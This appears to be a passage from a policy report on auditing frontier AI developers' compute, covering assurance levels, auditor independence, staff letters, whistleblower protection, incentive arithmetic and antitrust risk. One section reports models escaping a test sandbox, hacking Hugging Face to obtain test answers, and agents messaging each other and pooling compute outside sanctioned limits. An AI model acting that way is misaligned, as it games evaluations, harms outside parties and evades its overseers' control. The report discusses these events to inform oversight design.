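Other companies have given outside evaluators access for shorter periods. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company might run without permission. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Embedded evaluators are also one of the five principles Amodei proposed for legislation in November.

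### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had set out a more systematic plan in January. Under it, independent experts would verify what frontier developers claim about safety and security, and judge their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and the models it uses only internally. Auditors should also be able to see non-public information, including how the company allocates its compute. Three of the paper's many contributors work at METR, and others belong to organisations that could also carry out such audits.

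The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much an auditor has to take on trust. The last column below goes beyond the paper to illustrate what each level could mean for a compute figure.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status | Possible check on a compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on the company's information | The best current practice in January 2026, and the recommended baseline | Recalculate the total from figures the company supplies |
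| AAL-2 | How the company manages risk as a whole, with more non-public access and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Compare the log with cloud bills, the chip inventory and staff interviews |
| AAL-3 | More, because the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible | Re-run random samples on equipment that both sides trust |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not engaged in significant deception | Not yet feasible | Account for all chip-hours and search for hidden chips |

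METR's access at Anthropic resembles AAL-2 more than AAL-1. AAL-2 would be more than enough for a report to investors on spending. A cap on capabilities research would need stronger evidence because the company would gain from cheating. Ruling that out would require one of the two higher levels, which nobody can yet deliver.

The paper also recommends that an audit's conclusions expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. This is a sensible rule for compute. If a company's stock of chips grows fourfold in a year, or about 12% a month, an inventory that was complete on 1 January would be missing roughly a tenth of the chips by February. The paper proposes combining occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after major changes. A large new cluster would be an obvious reason for an extra check.

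Companies would get some protection in return. They could correct factual errors before publication. The public could receive a summary, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators received the full report. Auditors would use standard terms of engagement so that a company couldn't seek out a lenient auditor.

### Who can dismiss the checker

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

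METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public despite their closeness. It did so over the early-warning threshold in November, after Gyges wrote, and more sharply in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. But this record doesn't guarantee that METR will stay frank when a finding would cost the company billions of dollars. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, and it applies equally to evaluators who have no friends at Anthropic.

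| Checker | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who can end its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal verification team | Company managers | The company | Company managers |
| Financial internal audit | The board's audit committee approves its head | The company | The audit committee, for its head |
| Accord auditor | The company | The company | The company, within its contract |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invited it | METR's own funders, at least for the September evaluation | Anthropic could withdraw access |
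| US bank supervisor | A government agency | Often the banks, through compulsory fees | The agency or the legislature |

Banks often pay for their own supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its money from fees on those banks. A bank cannot refuse the fee or dismiss an examiner, so paying the fee does not make the examiners its employees. AI auditing could be funded the same way. If every frontier developer paid a fixed fee into a common fund, and a separate body assigned the auditors, a company could not punish an auditor for a harsh report by hiring a different one the next year.

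METR has so far avoided the question of payment by raising money elsewhere, with commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It did the September evaluation under an unpaid agreement. It still depends on Anthropic for access, without which it would have little to report. Ending that access outright would hurt Anthropic, because people would notice and ask why, but Anthropic could narrow it gradually with much less attention.

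Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology. It is also building its evaluation business with Anthropic, the company it will evaluate. Anthropic's test of independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Whether a partnership on this scale meets this test depends on how much of Accenture's evaluation income comes from Anthropic.

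Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and would require a waiting period for people moving between a company and its auditor, in either direction. They also want a body to audit the auditors, like the one that has overseen the accountants of US public companies since the Enron scandal. It would need the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 what governments could do to help, covering who funds embedded evaluators, what they may see and how they stay independent.

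Independence alone would not ensure that a company fixes the problems an evaluator finds. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure found that Fed supervisors had identified problems at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough. An embedded evaluator at Anthropic has less power than those supervisors, because it can publish a finding but cannot order the company to act.

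### How a team can help or hinder outside checks

An internal team makes outside checks more likely, mainly by reducing the work they require. A company's first audit would be slow because many of the mismatches would turn out to be broken sensors, duplicate entries and chips moved without an inventory update. Once an internal team has fixed these errors, an auditor can spend the time on the mismatches that remain. The team can also tell executives how much storage, how many chip-hours and how many staff an audit would need, which is harder to dismiss than a general assurance that verification is possible.

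FlashProve has shifted the debate on the narrow question of provable inference. Opponents could once object that proving a thousand tokens took 14 hours, but the argument is now about how many answers to sample. Anthropic published the code under an open licence, so other developers can measure the overhead themselves. The team also had reasons to build it that were unrelated to regulation, since developers can use such proofs to detect whether an intruder has tampered with their servers. A tool with this kind of use is much easier to fund than one that only auditors would use.

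A company could treat its internal team as a substitute for an outside audit. Executives could tell a regulator that specialists already verify the compute every week and that an audit would only duplicate their work. METR's May review is good evidence that outside reviewers can find mistakes that a company's own checks miss. Anthropic had summarised a staff survey on how its models affected research, and the summary counted one person's missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions. These mistakes were in the version of the report that Anthropic sent to METR, so the company's own checks had not caught them. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence from outside the report.

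A compute report could go wrong in the same way. If 5% of chip-hours have no recorded purpose and the team counts them all as something other than capabilities research, it could report that research as 15% of the total when the true share is as high as 20%. A team under pressure to publish every two weeks could easily make this convenient assumption without anyone lying, and after a few months it would be the standard method.

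The team can also end up controlling what the auditor sees if every request passes through the people whose work is being examined. To prevent this, the auditor should draw the samples, receive log hashes directly from the logging system, and be able to interview staff without the team present. The rules that set up the team should also fix a date for the first outside check, because a company with a working internal team will feel less pressure to arrange one later.

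## Advocacy by employees and outside groups

An internal team can check only what its company agrees to record, but other employees can push the company to record more. The largest recent campaign by AI company staff was in July 2026, when more than a thousand people asked the US government for ways to slow AI development. They asked nothing of their employers, and their statement does not mention checks on compute, but the campaign is still a useful guide to how much staff can influence a frontier developer.

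### What employees can do

Staff may help most by saying what is feasible. An executive who hears that an audit would delay research needs someone who knows the cluster to say whether that is true. An infrastructure engineer could explain that saving the state of the 70-day run every hour would take about 20 petabytes of storage, and estimate the cost. The July signatories include people with this kind of knowledge, such as Anthropic's infrastructure lead and OpenAI's pretraining systems lead.

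Staff can also petition their managers privately. A petition on compute verification could ask the company to log every job from a certain date, keep the saved states an auditor would need, and let METR compare the log with the chip inventory. Executives can grant such a request without seeming to give in to pressure, but they can also ignore it without anyone outside finding out. A public letter is harder to ignore, but it tends to be vaguer because hundreds of people at rival companies have to accept the wording.

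Employees have much more leverage when they can credibly threaten to leave. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him. Altman returned within days. A researcher with offers from two companies can apply a little of the same pressure by asking each whether it lets outsiders check its compute.

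An employee can refuse a task, such as launching an unlogged training run, though a colleague may do it instead. Resigning attracts more attention but ends the person's access to the evidence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Two senior Anthropic researchers who stayed at the company publicly agreed about the danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

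Coxon feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company to accept greater risks, but did not believe that Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. That fear may be justified, but it doesn't include a specific demand that Anthropic could meet.

### The July 2026 statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world deliberately pace automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down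 alone.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that day. It had 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total rose to 1,224 by the next day (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*) and to 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). By then Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, had also signed.

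Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the signatories include people from other parts of Google. All three shares are far below the more than 90% of OpenAI employees who joined the 2023 threat to leave.

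The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools.

Critics found it odd that people who run AI companies should need the government's help to slow down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories' point about competition reasonably answers the demand that one company stop, but it does not explain why a company should wait for the government before building the tools.

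John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said in a comment published with the joint statement that he wanted to see "labs start designing these mechanisms voluntarily", before the government gets involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with more openness in the United States about frontier training, and also to build the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". Both were speaking for themselves. Endorsing the statement does not oblige a company to show an auditor its workload log.

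Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the statement for understating the danger. He doubted, for example, that security measures or oversight could do much to contain AI systems that were rapidly improving themselves. Mowshowitz agreed with part of the criticism but defended the vague wording as necessary to get so many signatures. A staff letter on compute verification would face the same trade-off, because a thousand people can agree that the world needs "tools" but probably far fewer would agree on which records an inspector should see.

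### The Hugging Face incident

A week before the statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

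Employees can know something important for weeks before it reaches anyone with the authority to act. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) describes such a communication failure at the company. AI agents that should have been working separately had been leaving one another messages since May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but its significance was not clear to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July.

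The incident also shows a limit of compute records. The agents pooled computing power across evaluations that were supposed to be separate. A workload log would have accounted for every chip-hour by listing these jobs as evaluations, the purpose OpenAI had given them, even while the agents were using the chips to attack another company. To find the problem, an auditor would have had to read samples of what the agents were doing.

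OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible.

### Did staff move their leaders?

By September, companies whose employees had signed the July letter were slowing down or calling for a slowdown, but the letter cannot have persuaded Anthropic's leaders, who agreed with it before it appeared. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Within a week, Amodei was calling for "more serious and binding regulation", as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited its own June research on AI that improves itself. Staff may have persuaded their leaders earlier, in conversations that left no public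 record.

The letter did not lead Anthropic directly to a slowdown either. In mid-August the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Amodei asked the industry to slow down on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) mentions the two events together. The resignation may have influenced the timing, but Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) finds two reasons for the change of mind in Amodei's essay: AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face incident. Amodei had probably started writing the essay before Coxon left, since Puel's French edition, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte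 intégral)* (2026), takes about half an hour to read.

The incident explains OpenAI's actions better than the letter does. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that it had forced the company to pause training. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the breach began a broader shift in how AI companies think about safe scaling (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, so the letter probably put little if any employee pressure on the company.

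Meta is a better test of the letter's influence, because its chief executive disagreed. On the day that Meta's chief scientist and dozens of other employees signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta later joined the White House Accord, but the administration had negotiated it with all the companies that joined, including some where few or no employees had signed the letter, so the letter probably deserves little credit.

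The evidence therefore suggests that the letter played a modest role. The incident alarmed staff and leaders at about the same time, and some leaders had been worried for months. The letter made this shared concern visible across companies, which Schulman described as establishing "common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. It may also have helped in Washington, where similar warnings received little attention in February, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). But none of the four commitments in the September Accord would create the tools that the signatories wanted.

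Some signatories have since begun to design mechanisms themselves. In early September, Pachocki wrote that no lab could responsibly keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). In November he proposed common limits on development, based partly on perplexity, and published OpenAI's record on that measure. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and another July signatory, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

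OpenAI's and Anthropic's per-token error figures are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 700 on the usual logarithmic scale, the error is 0.70 per token over 1,000 tokens but 0.54 over 1,300. A limit of 0.6 per token would then stop one company and not the other. The developers could avoid this by dividing the total error by the number of characters.

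### Earlier campaigns with known results

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. After the news site Vox reported on the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them within days and released most former employees from the agreements they had signed. The demand to drop the terms was narrow and simple to meet, the documents were embarrassing, and former employees could easily tell whether the company had kept its word.

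Kokotajlo then helped to organise the "Right to Warn" letter of 4 June 2024, from current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, the signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a board-level safety committee.

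OpenAI had changed its exit terms before this letter appeared, so the letter can't have caused the change. Its broader demands were harder to turn into verifiable results. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the group had made few specific allegations. Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint in a newspaper article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. An employee with a compute log could make far more specific allegations.

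In April 2025, former OpenAI employees asked California's attorney general to stop the company's planned change to a for-profit structure. They called the plan a "palpable threat" to OpenAI's nonprofit mission (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The following month, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Others had also opposed the plan, so the former employees can claim only part of the credit, but they had appealed to an official with power over the outcome.

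In early 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which was refusing to remove certain limits on classified military work. Engadget reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company would draw the same red lines. The Defense Department then stopped using Claude, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that critics said the deal left broad room for military use. Few OpenAI employees could have checked whether the contract matched Altman's assurance.

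Employees who want compute verification should therefore ask for a specific action by a set date, such as giving METR read access to the workload log by 1 March, so that they can see whether the company has done it. A company could easily agree to a general request to "support verification" and then forget it.

### Employees' fears in November

By late 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen sources, who said the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit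 before safety or no longer understood how severe the risks were.

The two dozen sources were anonymous and too few to establish what most staff at two large companies think. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company dismissed the concerns. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

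Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal-only use would make compute verification more important, because customers and independent researchers can test a model that a company sells but may not know that an internal one exists. A complete workload log would show how much compute had gone into training the internal model and how much research it was doing.

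### Legal protection for whistleblowers

The "Right to Warn" letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect employees well enough, because they focus on illegal activity and many AI risks were not yet regulated. An employee could therefore be fired for reporting a danger that broke no law.

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

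SB 53's own whistleblower protection covers employees who work on safety incidents, and they are often not the ones who would notice hidden compute. For example, an engineer who maintains the scheduling software might find that 40,000 chips ran for three weeks without an entry in the workload log. SB 53 probably would not protect that engineer. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but leaving a job out of a voluntary log breaks no law.

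If a developer has promised a complete compute log in the framework it must follow under SB 53, a missing entry could violate the Act, and general whistleblower law would then protect an engineer who reported it. A precise clause on compute would therefore let the state penalise a breach and make it safer for staff to report one.

Federal securities law also protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can reward people whose information leads to large penalties. Anthropic is now a public company. If it put audited compute shares in its financial filings, an employee who knew the figures were materially false would have stronger protection than one who found an error in a blog post. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

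Whistleblowers can report a problem with compute without revealing much else. An engineer could give an auditor the location of the chips and the dates, and leave out the code, the data and the purpose of the experiment. This makes it harder for the company to argue that the report exposed trade secrets. However, the report has to reach someone with the right to inspect the chips, or the company can deny it.

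### How outside groups reach companies

Outside groups often try to make verification easier to adopt, since they can't refuse to work or threaten to leave as employees can. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, started a workshop in Berkeley with about 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and nonprofits. The participants mostly agreed on a minimal system, in which a developer declares its workloads and a verifier checks them with devices added outside the chips and a small cluster that lets out very little data. They also discussed ways around the conflict between network taps and level 5 encryption.

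The participants disagreed about whether a working system would change political decisions. Some thought it would answer the main argument for racing, which is that nobody can trust a rival to slow down. Others thought governments were racing because they expected to benefit, and that better tools alone would not stop them. The participants also found that too few people and too little money were holding the field back, and they planned small demonstrations using parts anyone can buy.

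Draft specifications and prototypes give a company's engineers something specific to accept or criticise. The level 5 security draft and FlashProve suggest that outside technical work can reach developers, although Anthropic had its own uses for FlashProve.

Public scorecards instead put pressure on companies by embarrassing them. In its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, the highest grade of any company, and OpenAI a C. Both received a D+ for existential safety, eWeek reports. Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on their published plans for containing an escaped model. OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, while Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, according to ZURB. The two scorecards measure different things, but a company can still choose to advertise only the one it prefers.

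There is little public evidence that such grades change what companies do. OpenAI earned its 3 mostly for pausing some workloads and describing its steps, and the Hugging Face incident is a more likely reason for those actions than the prospect of a grade. Legal caution is also an obstacle to such change. A lawyer told TechCrunch that a company could face a claim of deceptive marketing if it broke a very specific promise.

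A scorecard for compute verification could reduce this problem by giving little credit for promises. On a five-point scale, a developer might get one point for committing to an outside check, two for keeping complete records, and five once an auditor had tested the records and published a finding.

### Whose interests advocacy serves

Critics suspect that safety campaigns help the largest AI companies. The *Washington Examiner*'s *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic's proposals to letting the makers of patented drugs design an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. In this view, the companies use safety to justify rules that would keep out open models, which anyone can download and run. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, a rival letter defended open models. It eventually had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI but not Anthropic,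 according to Willison.

Amodei answered in August that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down (Fortune (2026)). Axios notes that some of the company's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, so they evidently did not see his warnings as good marketing. The 267 people who signed the July letter anonymously gained no publicity from it, although employees often own shares and would benefit if regulation protected their company's position.

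The objection applies more strongly to some forms of compute verification than others. A rule that data centres may run only approved models would favour companies with the staff to win approval, and could make open models difficult to use. Checking the compute totals of companies that control tens of thousands of chips would mostly burden the incumbents. Outside advocates have interests too, since firms such as Amodo and Lucid Computing could sell more verification tools if the law required them.

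## How competition between developers affects adoption

A frontier developer can want every company's compute verified and still refuse to go first, because most of the benefit goes to its rivals. Once an auditor has checked the developer's records, its rivals no longer have to assume the worst about what it is training, but the developer pays for the audit and learns little from it.

Suppose verification costs each of four developers $50 million a year, and each gains $30 million a year for every rival that an auditor has checked. The first company to volunteer loses $50 million. If all four take part, each gains $90 million, pays $50 million and ends up $40 million ahead. But a company that stays out while the other three take part keeps the whole $90 million. Each company therefore has a reason to call for universal verification without volunteering for it.

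### The cost of the check and the cost of the limit

The check is cheap by the industry's standards. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, re-running 300 segments of the 70-day training run would cost $5 million, compared with $168 million for the run itself. Storage, staff and lawyers would add to that. Losses from exposed secrets are harder to estimate, since one leaked research idea could be worth more to a rival than the whole audit costs. An audit after release would not delay the model, but a company that had to hold back a finished model for a month could lose much of its lead.

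A limit on development can cost far more. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to nearly $40 billion a year. If a company spending at that rate cut capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 15%, it would move about $20 billion worth of compute a year to other uses. It would earn some of that back by serving customers, but rivals without a cap would pull ahead.

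A company that resists an audit even when the audit isn't tied to a cap is probably worried about its secrets, and doing the re-runs in a sealed facility might satisfy it. If the company objects only once somebody proposes a cap, better protection for its secrets won't change its mind.

### When a developer keeps to a limit

A developer that cares only about money will keep to a shared limit if:

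chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the limit

If secretly breaking a cap would bring a developer $1 billion in extra profit and auditors have a 60% chance of detecting the breach, the penalty must exceed $1.67 billion to deter it. That threshold falls to $1.11 billion with a 90% chance of detection and rises to $10 billion with a 10% chance. Harsh penalties can therefore make up for weak detection, which is why Lifland and colleagues think whistleblowers might be enough to enforce some rules.

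Most of the fines in the laws and bills described earlier are much too small to deter such a breach. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not deter it even if detection were certain. Under the Schatz and Warner bill, fines of $250,000 a day would take 11 years to reach $1 billion. An order to stop selling is a stronger deterrent. A one-month ban could cost a developer with $40 billion of annual revenue up to $3.3 billion, enough to deter the breach if the chance of detection is above 30%.

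False accusations weaken the deterrent, because an honest developer also risks the penalty. What counts is how much cheating adds to that risk:

(chance of detection − chance of false accusation) × penalty > gain from breaking the limit

A good appeals procedure could do more for adoption than a bigger fine. With the overly tight tolerance in the re-computation example, an honest developer had a 26% chance of at least one false accusation. If auditors catch 60% of cheats, the penalty would have to rise to $2.94 billion to deter cheating, and an honest developer would face an expected loss of $765 million at every check. It would probably refuse to join, even if it were willing to respect the cap. If a second review cut false accusations to 1% without letting more cheats escape, a penalty of $1.69 billion would be enough, and the honest developer's expected loss would fall to $17 million.

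The model's biggest simplification is that it treats the gain as fixed. A company that thinks it is months away from automating AI research, or fears that a rival is, may value a head start at far more than $1 billion. In that case, no realistic fine would deter it, and the regulator would need to be able to stop the work.

### Alone, conditionally or by law

| Form of adoption | What deters a breach | Main weakness |
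|---|---|---|
| Alone | Loss of trust among staff and customers, or a small fine if the promise is in a legally binding framework | Rivals get the benefit without paying |
| Conditional on rivals | The rivals drop the limit too | A false alarm can end the arrangement |
| Imposed on all | Fines and orders to stop | Needs a legislature, and reaches only companies under its law |

A developer that limits itself alone faces the weakest penalty for breaking that limit and a strong temptation to do so, since its rivals have not slowed down. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

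Under conditional adoption, each company takes part only if certain rivals do. In the four-company example, one refusal now ends the whole scheme, so a company that refuses gets nothing instead of $90 million, while joining is worth $40 million. Anthropic made a conditional offer in June 2026. Felstead reports that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Version 3 of its safety framework follows similar reasoning.

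Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies could reduce risk step by step once they all trusted the same outside assessments. They compare this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round but can lose the other's cooperation in later ones. They call the arrangement very fragile because one defection could lead everyone to resume racing.

A false alarm, like a real breach, could lead companies to abandon the limit. If auditors check four honest companies every quarter, and each check has a 5% chance of producing a false accusation, the chance of at least one false accusation within a year is 56%. The companies would need to agree beforehand to keep to the limit until a second review has confirmed the breach.

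Developers have to decide whose participation in a verification scheme is essential. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helps its members share information, but those members do not include SpaceXAI or any startups, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). A scheme that covered only the forum's members would leave out one of their competitors.

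If a law requires verification, no company has to go first. All four companies pay their $50 million, and none can benefit without taking part. The government can also set a penalty large enough to deter violations, which a company cannot credibly impose on itself.

### Does one company's example draw in the others?

Amodei's case for going first is the "race to the top". If researchers prefer to work for a company that lets outsiders check it, or businesses prefer to buy from one, verification can pay for itself. In the example, a company that earned an extra $60 million in annual profit this way would be $10 million ahead even if no other company took part. Rivals would then have to copy it to win back staff and customers. Once they all did, the first company would lose its advantage, but none could drop the checks without losing business.

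The events of September 2026 appear to support this. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called on governments to make other developers match it. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, within a day, Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote only, "Dario is right."

But OpenAI may not have been reacting to Anthropic's example. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed days later that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). OpenAI also had its own reason to invite outsiders in, because its models had hacked Hugging Face. METR's October exercise at OpenAI gave outsiders useful access, but not the ongoing presence that Altman had promised. The other companies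 that agreed to outside auditors did so in the White House Accord, where a government had negotiated the terms.

Developers have more reason to keep compute records private because the records reveal more about their strategy. In August, Lifland and colleagues thought companies were unlikely to unilaterally share information such as their compute allocation, since it was not in their competitive interest. Anthropic published some figures the following month, so Lifland and colleagues were too pessimistic about at least one company. It is unclear whether any rival has done the same.

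Anthropic has also imitated OpenAI, for example by answering its perplexity record with figures of its own. Companies seem fairly willing to copy a disclosure that takes little effort and makes their models look good. There is no sign yet that pressure from customers or job applicants has led any company to open its workload log. It is too early to tell whether rivals will copy a step that slows them down, such as the 14-day wait and delayed training run that Anthropic announced on 30 November.

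### The antitrust problem

Conditional adoption requires rivals to make agreements with each other, and antitrust law polices such agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the justification.

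Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output. Even under the rule of reason, the court might not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California over an alleged agreement to slow down. They want triple damages and a court order against the conduct. They argue that slower progress makes paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite July's staff statement as an early sign of coordination.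 They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

Stan reports that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They have no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. It is doubtful that a post such as Musk's amounts to an agreement, since it commits his company to nothing. Still, if 20 million subscribers had each lost $5, triple damages would come to $300 million.

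Amodei had foreseen the problem. His essay asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though officials would not have to join them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. The plaintiffs cite both remarks. They say the request proves that the companies knew the risk, and that the decision to go ahead proves intent. But Amodei and Altman may have meant different things. Each company can invite evaluators without its rivals' consent, whereas the common limits in Amodei's second step require the companies to agree.

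Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later dismissed the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", or protecting the leaders from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

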